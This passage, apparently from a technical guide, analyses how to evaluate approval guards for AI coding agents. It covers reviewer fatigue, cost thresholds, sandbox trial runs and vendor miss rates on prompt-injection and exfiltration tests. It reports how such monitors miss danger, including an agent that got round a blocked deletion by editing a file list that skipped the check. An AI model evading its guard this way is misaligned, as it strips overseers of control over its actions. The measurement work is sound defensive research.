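| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to review |
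|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action was worse than using the best review rate at all three capacities. In this model, reviewing a safe action prevents no harm but brings the reviewer closer to exhaustion before the next dangerous action arrives.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and he calls it a modelling result, not a finding about real people. If r stayed constant, reviewing everything would let the least danger through in the same simulation.

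The 64% and 72% figures aren't targets for a real guard either. Turan has only 125 actions, two thirds of them dangerous, so 64% means 80 reviews. A busy coding agent might propose 1,000 actions in a day, and 64% of those would be 640 reviews. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be over capacity for nearly all of them, catching only one dangerous action in five. Fatigue depends on the number of reviews, so a team should set a limit per reviewer rather than a share of traffic.

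Turan's model also leaves the reviewer's time out of its calculation of the best review rate, so at that rate a reviewer with a capacity of 10 still does 80 reviews, even though their catch rate reaches its 20% floor at the 50th. Under the cost rule above, a reviewer who refuses 3% of safe actions is worth asking only while they catch at least 23% of dangerous ones. On Turan's curve, the reviewer drops below that level about 38 reviews after reaching capacity, so the guard should stop asking by then.

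Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of commands as a session went on, as Turan's curve predicts, but their rates were lower than the curve assumes. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, which he concedes is optimistic, and never falls below 20%. The testers started at 17%, already below that minimum, and fell to 5%. On Turan's curve, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would still be perfect at the point where the testers had fallen to 5%. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, because testers who reached 50 prompts in a session could have been faster and less careful from the start.

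If the testers are representative, reviewers miss most of what they should catch even before they get tired. Keeping them fresh would raise their catch rate from 5% to 17% at most. A designer would gain much more by finding a reviewer who catches 80% when fresh.

Such reviewers exist in other fields. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. This 12-point drop matched the testers', but the radiologists were still worth asking at the end. With f at 3%, the drop would narrow the running example's review band from 0.29–3.4% to 0.35–2.2%.

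Turan also notes that an attacker could take advantage of a tired reviewer, which is another reason to keep routine prompts rare.

### Spending limited attention

If a reviewer has time for only some of the actions in the review band, the guard should send those where review saves the most. The saving is the cost of the better automatic decision minus the cost of review. This table uses the reviewer who misses 10% of dangerous actions and refuses 3% of safe ones.

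| p | Better automatic decision | Its cost | Cost of review | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Allow | 2.50 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 1% | Block | 4.95 | 1.65 | 3.30 |
| 2% | Block | 4.90 | 2.15 | 2.75 |
| 5% | Block | 4.75 | 3.64 | 1.11 |
| 30% | Block | 3.50 | 16.11 | None |

Review reduces expected loss most for actions with a risk near 0.99%, where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss. Sending the riskiest actions first would use the reviewer's time on cases that the guard could block with little expected loss. When the reviewer has less time, the band of actions sent for review should narrow toward 0.99% from both sides.

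Each prompt can also tire the reviewer, making them more likely to miss danger in later prompts. Suppose a reviewer is past capacity on Turan's curve, so that one more prompt lowers the catch rate on every later prompt by two percentage points. If 20 more prompts will follow that day, each with a 1% chance of danger, the extra prompt adds an expected loss of 20 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 500 = 2. This raises the cost of asking from 1 to 3. For a reviewer who currently misses 10%, the band narrows from 0.26%–7.0% to 0.70%–3.4%.

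A team with several reviewers also has to decide who gets which case. Researchers call this problem *learning to defer*. Unlike a selective classifier, a system that learns to defer also estimates whether a reviewer would do better.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF for teams with fixed workloads. It has three parts:

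1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model takes the details of a case and the identity of a reviewer, and estimates the probability that this reviewer would decide the case correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one reviewer's decision per case.
3. A solver takes a batch of cases, such as a day's work, and finds the assignment with the highest total expected correctness, without giving anyone more cases than they have time for.

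Unequal error costs come in during training, where each example counts in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong.

The third part matters because the best reviewer can't take everything. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time to review one action. Ana would judge a database migration correctly 95% of the time and a package installation 90% of the time. Ben would judge the migration correctly 60% of the time and the installation 85% of the time. Ana is better at both. If the installation comes first and goes to her, Ben gets the migration, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.50. If Ana gets the migration and Ben the installation, it is 1.80.

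Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. They report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It significantly outperformed an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, which differed in how many applications the system flagged and in the cost ratio. In the sixth, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. That result should worry a guard's designer, because a missed fraud in that scenario cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, close to the running example's ratio of 100. At that cost ratio, the second model ranked the analysts' right and wrong decisions worse than chance. DeCCaF still outperformed the earlier method at the same ratio when the system flagged more applications.

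Alves and colleagues also made sure their simulated analysts were worth asking, by requiring each analyst's decisions to cost less, on average, than automatically rejecting every flagged application. Anthropic's testers would fail that condition at the running example's error costs. DeCCaF also assigns cases in batches, while a coding agent waits for each answer, so a guard could use the solver only where many requests queue for the same team.

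Alves and colleagues raise a fairness problem that would affect any such team. The system may send the hardest cases to the most skilled person, whose record then looks worse than a colleague's. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows fair comparisons and supplies new training data.

DeCCaF treats each reviewer's skill as fixed for the day, whereas FALCON, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, allows for it to change as they review more cases. FALCON decides whether to send a case to the person based on the case itself and how many they have already reviewed. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes over a whole sequence, because each referral affects how well the person handles later cases. The training also penalises FALCON if the number of cases it sends falls outside a set range.

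Their simulated reviewer first warms up and then tires along an S-shaped curve. After the warm-up, accuracy after ρ reviews is

w(ρ) = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ₀)))

where ρ₀ is the number of reviews at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its base, and k sets how steep the drop is. With a peak of 100%, a base of 70%, k = 0.1 and ρ₀ = 37.5, accuracy is 85% after about 38 reviews and 73% after 60.

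On four image datasets, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all coverage levels, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best rival method's. With a reviewer who tired quickly, its lead on one of those datasets grew to between four and five points. FALCON also outperformed the rival methods when Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated reviewer the radiologists' fatigue pattern. When the reviewer hardly tired, combining person and machine gave no improvement at intermediate coverage levels.

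These experiments used only a simulated reviewer, which is as likely to make a mistake on an easy case as on a hard one and tires equally from every case. FALCON also counts all errors equally. DeCCaF handles unequal costs but not fatigue, so a guard's designer would need parts of both. A simple way to combine them is to keep the thresholds from the start of this section and raise m as the day's count of reviews goes up.

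Another way to save attention is to let some doubtful actions run and tell the user afterwards. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent that sorts its actions into three groups. It runs the most familiar ones silently, runs the middle group and lists those actions in a summary, and asks before running the rest. Of the 21 engineers they surveyed, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

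Hedwig adjusts its boundaries to the user's past approvals and refusals, so if people approve by reflex, it will learn to stop asking. Shukla and colleagues tested it on 11 operations with invented users. For a cautious user, a language model acting as judge decided that four operations needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code with written rules asked about only two of the four. For a permissive user, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still asked four times. The test is too small to show much more than that the idea works. Listing an action afterwards makes sense only if someone can still undo it.

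### Asking a slower model

The reviewer can be a person or a second model, because the thresholds apply to any reviewer with a known R, m and f. A model usually costs less per review and doesn't get tired.

OpenAI's Codex works this way in its Auto-review mode. The agent normally runs in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When it tries to act outside those limits, a separate reviewer agent decides whether the action should run and gives a reason. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is trained to complete the user's task, which can lead it to treat approval as an obstacle.

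According to OpenAI, sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users, whose rate Anthropic considers a sign of reflexive clicking. Approval rates alone don't show which reviewer is better, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of requests if 99% of them were safe.

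The cost formula can divide the work between a model and a person. Suppose a slower model costs a tenth as much to ask as a person (R = 0.1), misses 15% of dangerous actions and refuses 1% of safe ones. The person misses 10% and refuses 3%, as before. The cheapest choice is then to

- allow below 0.035%
- ask the model between 0.035% and 4%
- ask the person between 4% and 7%
- block above 7%

The person's lower miss rate is worth the extra cost over the model only at higher risks. The range of risks where the person is the better choice is narrow, and a slightly better model would eliminate it.

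However, a model reviewer may miss the same things as the guard. If both read only the request and the command, and the danger is in a script that the command runs, a second reading may not help. The reviewer needs evidence that the guard didn't have, such as the contents of the script.

### Running the action first

Caper, the system from Wu and colleagues described earlier, gets that evidence by running each command in a sandbox first. The full record of what the command does is too long to be useful, at a median of 62.5 kilobytes, so Caper reduces it to a report of about 0.9 kilobytes. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempted network connections, output, and reads of sensitive files such as stored passwords. A separate model then compares these effects with the user's request.

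In one recorded case, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The script also read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses. Nothing in the request or the command suggested this, but the report included both actions, and the model blocked the command.

To measure false blocks, Wu and colleagues gave each of 102 dangerous tasks a harmless twin. The twin has the same request and command, but the tool that the command runs does no damage, so a reviewer who reads only the request and command can't tell the two apart. The table compares versions of the same reviewing model.

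| What the reviewing model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Giving the model more of the conversation reduced harm but increased false blocks. Having it predict the command's effects reduced harm the most, but it remained just as likely to block the harmless twins. Only giving it the command's real effects reduced both harm and false blocks.

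This makes a large difference to the condition for a review band. With the observed effects, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins, a difference of 83 points. Without them, the model refused 61.8% of the harmless commands, so the difference would be at most 38 points even if it caught every harmful one. In the running example, a review without the effects would be worth at most 1.9, compared with 4.1 for Caper.

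These tasks favour Caper because Wu and colleagues designed them to hide the harm inside tools. The gain was smaller on SABER, a broader benchmark by other researchers. There, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six existing systems and 19.7% with no approval step. The agent also finished fewer tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval step (57.4%). The reviewing model also needs to be capable. With a weaker model, adding the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

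The decision has to come before the changes become permanent. Another system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of what its command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Caper's median decision takes 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same model takes without the report. The sandbox adds about half a second for each allowed command. This is fast enough for many actions, but Caper handles only shell commands, and a command may behave differently when it runs again outside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues also didn't test Caper against attackers who know how it works and might, for example, write a script that does its damage later.

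A trial run can't settle every doubtful case either. In the example of the old branches, the sandbox has no network access, so the report would show an attempt to contact the shared server but not which branches the command would have deleted there. Even a complete list wouldn't show whether the user meant to delete them, so the guard would still have to ask. It could name the branches on the shared server and ask whether to delete those too. The contrast between refused prompts and rejected plans gives some reason to expect that people would read such a question more carefully than a raw command, but none of these studies tested this.

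## Measuring a guard on a labelled test set

To find out how often a guard is wrong, a team collects actions, labels each one safe or dangerous, and has the guard score them all. If the team saves the scores, it can try every threshold later without running the model again. Turan did this with his 125 actions. Visitors to his demonstration page, *Headroom*, can drag the threshold and watch the errors change.

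Dangerous actions are slow to collect. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone has to read about 100,000 logged actions to find 100. The 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic used came from staff sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Most teams write extra dangerous cases or pick hard ones on purpose, so their choices determine the prevalence of dangerous actions in the test set. Prevalence affects selective risk, expected cost and coverage, but not the miss rate or the needless-review rate, because each of those two rates is a share of one class.

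### Sweeping the threshold

The ten invented actions from the first section are enough to show the procedure. Suppose the guard can only allow an action or send it for review, and that a false allow costs 500 and a review costs 1.

| Allow scores below | Miss rate | Needless-review rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (review everything) | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0% | Undefined | 1.0 |
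| 30 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 60% | 17% | 50.4 |
| 75 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 80% | 25% | 100.2 |
| 101 (allow everything) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 100% | 30% | 150.0 |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 50 removes the review of one unlisted package, which scored 40, but multiplies the cost by 100. A team that reported only coverage would see an improvement from 50% to 60%.

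A guard that also blocks has two thresholds, so the team has to try pairs of them and report the false-block rate too. With either kind of guard, the team should choose thresholds on one part of the labelled data and report error rates on another, because the threshold that does best on one set of labels usually does worse on new actions.

### AURC

Two guards can be hard to compare when each has its own threshold. The *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, avoids choosing one by averaging the selective risk over every level of coverage. For a guard that only allows or reviews, sort the N test actions from the lowest risk score to the highest. Then

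R(k) = (dangerous actions among the k lowest-scored) / k

AURC = (1/N) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)]

R(k) is the selective risk when the guard allows the k actions it scores as safest. In the ten-action example, the five lowest-scored actions are safe, so R(k) is zero up to k = 5. For k = 6 to 10, it is 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 3/10. The AURC is the mean of all ten values, which is 1.08/10 = 0.108.

A lower AURC is better, but 0.108 is hard to interpret without knowing what the best and worst guards would get on the same actions. If the scores were random, an average of 30% of the allowed actions would be dangerous at every level of coverage, so the AURC would average 0.30. A guard that ranked all seven safe actions below all three dangerous ones would get 0.065. It couldn't reach zero because the AURC includes the case where the guard allows every action.

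For a large test set with prevalence π, a random ranking gets π and a perfect one gets about π + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π).

| Share of dangerous actions | AURC of a random ranking | AURC of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 66.4% | 0.664 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |

A guard that scores actions at random could therefore have an AURC of 0.001 on live traffic, and a guard that ranks them well could have an AURC of 0.35 on a hard test set. CorrectGuard's AURCs also can't be compared directly with Turan's, because Faulkner and colleagues started from much lower unranked baselines.

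Subtracting the perfect ranking's AURC from the guard's gives the *excess AURC*, which some researchers use to measure ranking alone. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) cite work showing that the excess still depends on how accurate the classifier was to begin with. They also object that AURC gives too much weight to the classifier's most confident mistakes. When a dangerous action swaps places with the safe one just below it, only one of the N risks changes. R(1) rises by 1 if the dangerous action moves from second-lowest to lowest, but R(100) rises by only 1/100 if it moves from 101st-lowest to 100th-lowest.

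Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of dangerous actions the guard allowed by N, the total number of actions, instead of by k, the number allowed, so every swap counts equally. When they ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence by AUGRC instead, the order changed substantially on five of six datasets.

AURC's heavy penalty is easier to defend for a guard. As the threshold rises, the lowest-scored dangerous action is the first to get through, so a designer has good reason to care about it most. However, averaging determines the size of the penalty, regardless of how much harm a false allow does.

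A bigger problem for guards is that AURC weights all coverage levels equally, including ones nobody would use. A guard that decides 99% of a coding agent's actions on its own will never run at 20% coverage. Traub and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend averages over all thresholds for comparing methods, and the selective risk at a fixed threshold for judging a particular application.

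### Turan's 125 actions

Turan wanted a hard test, so 54 of his 125 actions are ambiguous, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server. Another 23 are disguised, such as a command to delete everything, written in an encoding that hides the words. Another 16 look alarming, but 12 of these are harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that one command can restore. The rest are clearer. Turan labelled all the actions himself, and other labellers would disagree with some of his choices.

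Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Anthropic's Haiku, a small language model, gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100. Turan then assigned these costs.

| Label | Actions | Cost if allowed | Cost if sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

The guard's AURC was 0.374, and the policy with the lowest loss was to send almost everything to a person. Catching every dangerous action meant reviewing nearly 100% of the safe ones too. Turan concludes that the guard can't safely decide by itself on inputs like these.

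The guard's ranking was better than its AURC of 0.374 makes it sound. Turan's label counts include 83 dangerous actions out of 125, so a random ranking would get an AURC of about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30, though he doesn't report these limits. The guard's score is 80% of the way from random to perfect.

The problem is with the lowest scores. At a threshold of 10, the guard sent 88% of the 42 safe actions to review, so five scored below 10. If no dangerous action had scored that low, allowing those five would have led to a lower total loss than reviewing everything. It didn't, so at least one dangerous action must also have scored below 10.

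Allowing just one or two actions that should be blocked is enough to decide the result. Reviewing an action costs 1, so allowing a safe one saves 1. Allowing one that should be blocked costs 50, which is 49 more than reviewing it. The set has only 42 safe actions, so a threshold that allows even one of the 31 worst actions costs more than reviewing everything, however well the guard ranks the other 124.

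A few badly placed actions could also account for most of the gap in AURC. An otherwise perfect ranking of this set would get about 0.36 with two dangerous actions at the very bottom and about 0.38 with three. Many other orderings would also give 0.374, so the rest of the ranking may not have been perfect. Still, a team with this result should read the lowest-scored dangerous actions before deciding that the guard can't tell safe from dangerous. If the missed actions use the same trick, such as an encoded command, a fixed rule might catch them.

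When Turan replaced Haiku with Sonnet, a larger model, the AURC fell to 0.351 and the optimal threshold rose from 0 to 10, so the guard could allow a few actions by itself. He calls the gain modest and warns that it may be smaller than the uncertainty in the labels. It closes about 30% of the gap between Haiku's AURC and that of a perfect ranking. Repeating the Haiku run three times changed the AURC by only a few thousandths, which shows that the model's scores are stable but not whether another 125 actions would give the same result.

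AURC also leaves out Turan's cost table and counts an unapproved package and a disguised deletion as one error each. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that selective risk typically uses this count, and argues that measures should allow for other loss functions. With Turan's costs of 5 and 50 as the loss, a random ranking of his actions would have an AURC of 14.5, and a perfect ranking about 3.1.

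### The same costs at a realistic prevalence

Turan warns that his choice of 50 to 1 drives the result. The mix of actions matters at least as much, as the two simplest policies show. On his test set:

- Reviewing everything costs (42 × 1 + 52 × 0 + 31 × 1) / 125 = 0.58 per action.
- Allowing everything costs (52 × 5 + 31 × 50) / 125 = 14.5 per action.

Now suppose 1% of actions in live traffic need approval, 0.1% should be blocked and the rest are safe. These shares are invented, but they are closer to the usual mix of actions a coding agent takes.

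| | Review everything | Allow everything |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's test set | 0.58 | 14.5 |
| Assumed live traffic | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The order reverses between the test set and live traffic, even though the guard and the cost table are the same. On the test set, having no guard costs 25 times as much as reviewing everything, but in live traffic it costs about a tenth as much as reviewing everything.

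The live agent may still need a guard, since a threshold between the two extremes may beat both. To do so, the guard has to send fewer than about 10% of safe actions to review, even if it catches every dangerous one. On the test set, it sent 26% of them at a threshold of 35. The rate would probably be far lower in live use, because more than a quarter of Turan's safe actions are traps that he chose because they look dangerous. A team that wants to know how the guard would perform in live use therefore has to measure needless reviews on ordinary traffic. The hard cases are still useful for finding weaknesses.

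### Anthropic's two-stage guard

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of auto mode, the guard in Claude Code, used three datasets. It measured false blocks on ordinary traffic and misses on data from a separate source.

| | Real tool calls from staff (10,000) | Real overeager actions (52) | Synthetic exfiltration attempts (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | False-block rate | Miss rate | Miss rate |
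| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" means the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The synthetic attempts, many of them disguised, include uploading sensitive data and hiding passwords in web addresses.

The second stage runs only on actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but can't catch ones the first stage missed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. In this test, it released about 95% of the safe actions that the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones.

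Whether the second stage is worth having depends on the costs. It pays for itself unless the extra misses cost more than the false blocks it removes. Using the cost formula from before, with no human review, the first stage alone is cheaper when

π × A × (0.17 − 0.066) > (1 − π) × B × (0.085 − 0.004)

which rearranges to

(odds of danger) × (A/B) > 0.081/0.104, or about 0.78

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999, so removing the second stage would be worthwhile only if the cost ratio exceeded about 780. In 100,000 actions, removing it would prevent about ten false allows and add about 8,100 false blocks. If the assumed prevalence is roughly right, Anthropic has in effect decided, by running both stages, that one false allow is not as bad as 780 false blocks. At a prevalence of 1 in 100, the threshold would be 77.

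The same calculation gives the cheapest policy for any cost ratio at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

| Cost ratio A/B | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 5 | No guard |
| 5 to 780 | Both stages |
| 780 to about 14,000 | First stage alone |
| Above about 14,000 | Block everything |

The running example's ratio of 100 is well inside the range for both stages. The earlier estimates for deletions from a production database imply a ratio of 2,000 or more, which is outside that range, so a designer should consider letting the first stage's answer stand for those commands.

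These limits are rough because the difference between the two miss rates is only five or six of the 52 actions. A change of one action would move the limit of 780 to about 660 or 950. Since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, the rate may be an average over several runs. If every dangerous action were an exfiltration attempt, the limit would be about 2,100, because the second stage releases fewer of those.

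The 0.4%, or about 40 blocked tool calls in 10,000, also needs some caution because Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked calls were safe. If it assumed that all ordinary traffic was safe, but 1 in 1,000 calls was dangerous, then about eight of the 40 blocks were correct.

The 52 overeager actions come from sessions where someone noticed the danger, at the time or later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a guard to detect.

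### One guard with many miss rates

Anthropic calls the 17% rate "the honest number", and it is the only one based on real mistakes by an agent. Other tests of the same product have produced very different rates.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered, and whether the setting was low-risk or high-risk. Each permitted target was next to similar ones that belonged to another person or project. A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined which targets the user had authorised.

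The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised ones, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones, a false-block rate of 19.8%. It allowed 17 of the 22 unauthorised branch deletions, although Anthropic lists a request to clean up old branches among its examples of what the guard should stop.

This is partly because many actions never reached the model that checks them. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, since users can review them through version control. In these tests, the project folder held files listing the current jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list instead. Ji and colleagues therefore give two sets of rates.

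| Actions counted | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the guard's model checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The first row measures what happens to a user of the product, and the second measures how accurately the model classifies the actions it checks. A better model would not catch the 51 unauthorised edits that skipped the check. One error rate is lower in the first row and the other is lower in the second, so a vendor could make either rate look better just by choosing which actions to count.

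The miss rate was somewhat lower in the high-risk settings than in the low-risk ones (74.7% against 88.1%), but the false-block rate was almost four times as high (34.8% against 9.2%). Overall, the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% without the guard to 32.8% with it.

Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their tasks are also artificial, with imitation command-line tools. A language model judged each action against the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

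The table lists miss rates for auto mode from several tests. The guard changed between some of them.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the guard | 7% |
| Commands planted in the study of paid testers | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 17% |
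| Unauthorised actions that the model checked, from Ji and colleagues | 70.3% |
| All unauthorised actions, from the same study | 81.0% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks and held back others. After Anthropic gave the guard more information about the project it was protecting, the miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic never saw, the guard caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. The results on the held-back attacks are good evidence that the improvement is real. But Anthropic published no new false-block rate with these results, so they don't show whether the guard got better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones or just blocked more. Anthropic warns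 against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Any number in this table would be a truthful answer to a buyer who asks for "the miss rate". The useful number is the miss rate measured on actions like those the buyer's own agent will propose.

### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI published figures for Auto-review, the guard in its Codex agent. In the earlier illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the guard denied seven of the 720 requests it checked, which is 1% of those requests and 0.07% of all actions.

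Internal traffic contains too few dangerous scenarios to measure how much danger the guard catches, so Trębacz and colleagues measured this on separate, mostly synthetic cases.

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
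| Prompt injection, with destructive deletions and data tampering added | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The headline figure for prompt injection is 99.3% of attacks caught, which leaves out two kinds of attack. A footnote gives the figure with them included, 90.2%, which raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the guard allowed most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, some of those cases are mislabelled, and the fix is to relabel them individually. Dropping both categories also removes the serious deletions that the guard missed.

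The MonitoringBench figure counts whole sequences of actions. The guard gets credit for a sequence if it would reject any action in it, which is easier than rejecting a particular one. If the guard had an independent 50% chance of catching each of five dangerous steps, it would get credit for 97% of such sequences. This is a fair measure if the first rejection stops the attack, but not if the damage happens before then.

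To measure false blocks, OpenAI looked at requests that users had approved by hand and found that the guard approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% count as friction, although some of those users may have approved something dangerous. Suppose 1% of requests were dangerous, and users approved 86% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and 97% of the safe ones. Then about 0.9% of the approved requests would be dangerous, so a perfect guard would also approve 99.1%.

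### Why the two vendors' numbers don't compare

Anthropic's 17% miss rate on overeager actions and the 9.7% calculated from OpenAI's figures come from different guards on different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

| | Anthropic, auto mode | OpenAI, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 52 from real sessions | Synthetic cases |
| Miss rate on them | 17% | 9.7% |
| Safe actions | Staff tool calls | Requests that users had approved |
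| Safe actions stopped | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Actions that skip the guard | File reads, searches, edits inside the project | Everything inside the sandbox |

The synthetic cases could be easier or harder than the real ones. On Anthropic's data, the same guard missed 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts and 17% of real overeager actions, so its miss rate can differ threefold depending on the source and kind of cases.

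The false-block rates have different denominators. Codex's guard checks only requests to leave the sandbox, which are probably riskier than the average tool call. Stopping 0.9% of those requests interrupts the agent less often than stopping 0.4% of all its actions would. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 tool calls include the reads and edits that skip the check. If they do, the rate among the calls its guard's model checked is higher than 0.4%.

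Running both products on one test removes some of these differences. Anthropic commissioned such a test from Trajectory Labs. It had 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The last column compares complete products, not just their guards, and Claude Code did better. Anthropic's models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review cut the attacks' success rate by about two thirds. Comparing the guards would require giving both the same proposed actions, whichever model had written them. Trajectory Labs also used a browser connection without either company's built-in protections, and OpenAI had released a newer version of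 Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### What each measure hides

A guard's error rates are easier to interpret when they are reported in pairs, along with the source of the test actions. The table lists the weakness of each measure when it is reported alone.

| Measure | What it hides | A bad guard that looks good |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Which kind of error the guard makes | One that allows everything is 99.9% accurate when 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous |
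| Miss rate | How much safe work the guard stops | One that blocks everything misses nothing |
| False-block rate | Missed danger and the number of reviews | One that sends everything to a person never blocks |
| Needless-review rate | Missed danger and false blocks | One that allows everything asks nobody |
| Coverage | Whether the decisions are right | One that decides by coin toss has 100% coverage |
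| Selective risk | How few actions the guard decides, and what the errors cost | One that allows everything has a risk of 0.1% when 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous |
| AURC | The threshold in use, the error costs and the prevalence | One with random scores gets 0.001 at the same prevalence |
| Approval rate | Whether the approved actions were safe | One that approves everything causes no friction |
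| Expected cost | The assumed costs and prevalence | On Turan's test set, one that reviews everything beats one that allows everything by 25 to 1 |

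## Scoring a guard when reviewers disagree

Miss rates, false-block rates and AURC all compare a guard's decisions with a *reference label*, the answer the team treats as correct for each action. People supply these labels, and they often disagree about the same action. The team needs to know how much its labellers disagree, why, and how much this changes the guard's score.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

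Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 100 actions.

| | Ben: safe | Ben: dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: safe | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Ana: dangerous | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 80 actions. But they would also agree on many if each handed out the same number of labels at random. Both would choose "safe" 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75% of the time and "dangerous" 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75% of the time, which makes 57.5% in total. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

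κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when danger is rare. Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 10,000 ordinary actions, and each marks 20 as dangerous, but only 10 actions are marked by both. They agree on 99.8% of the actions, yet their kappa is 0.50.

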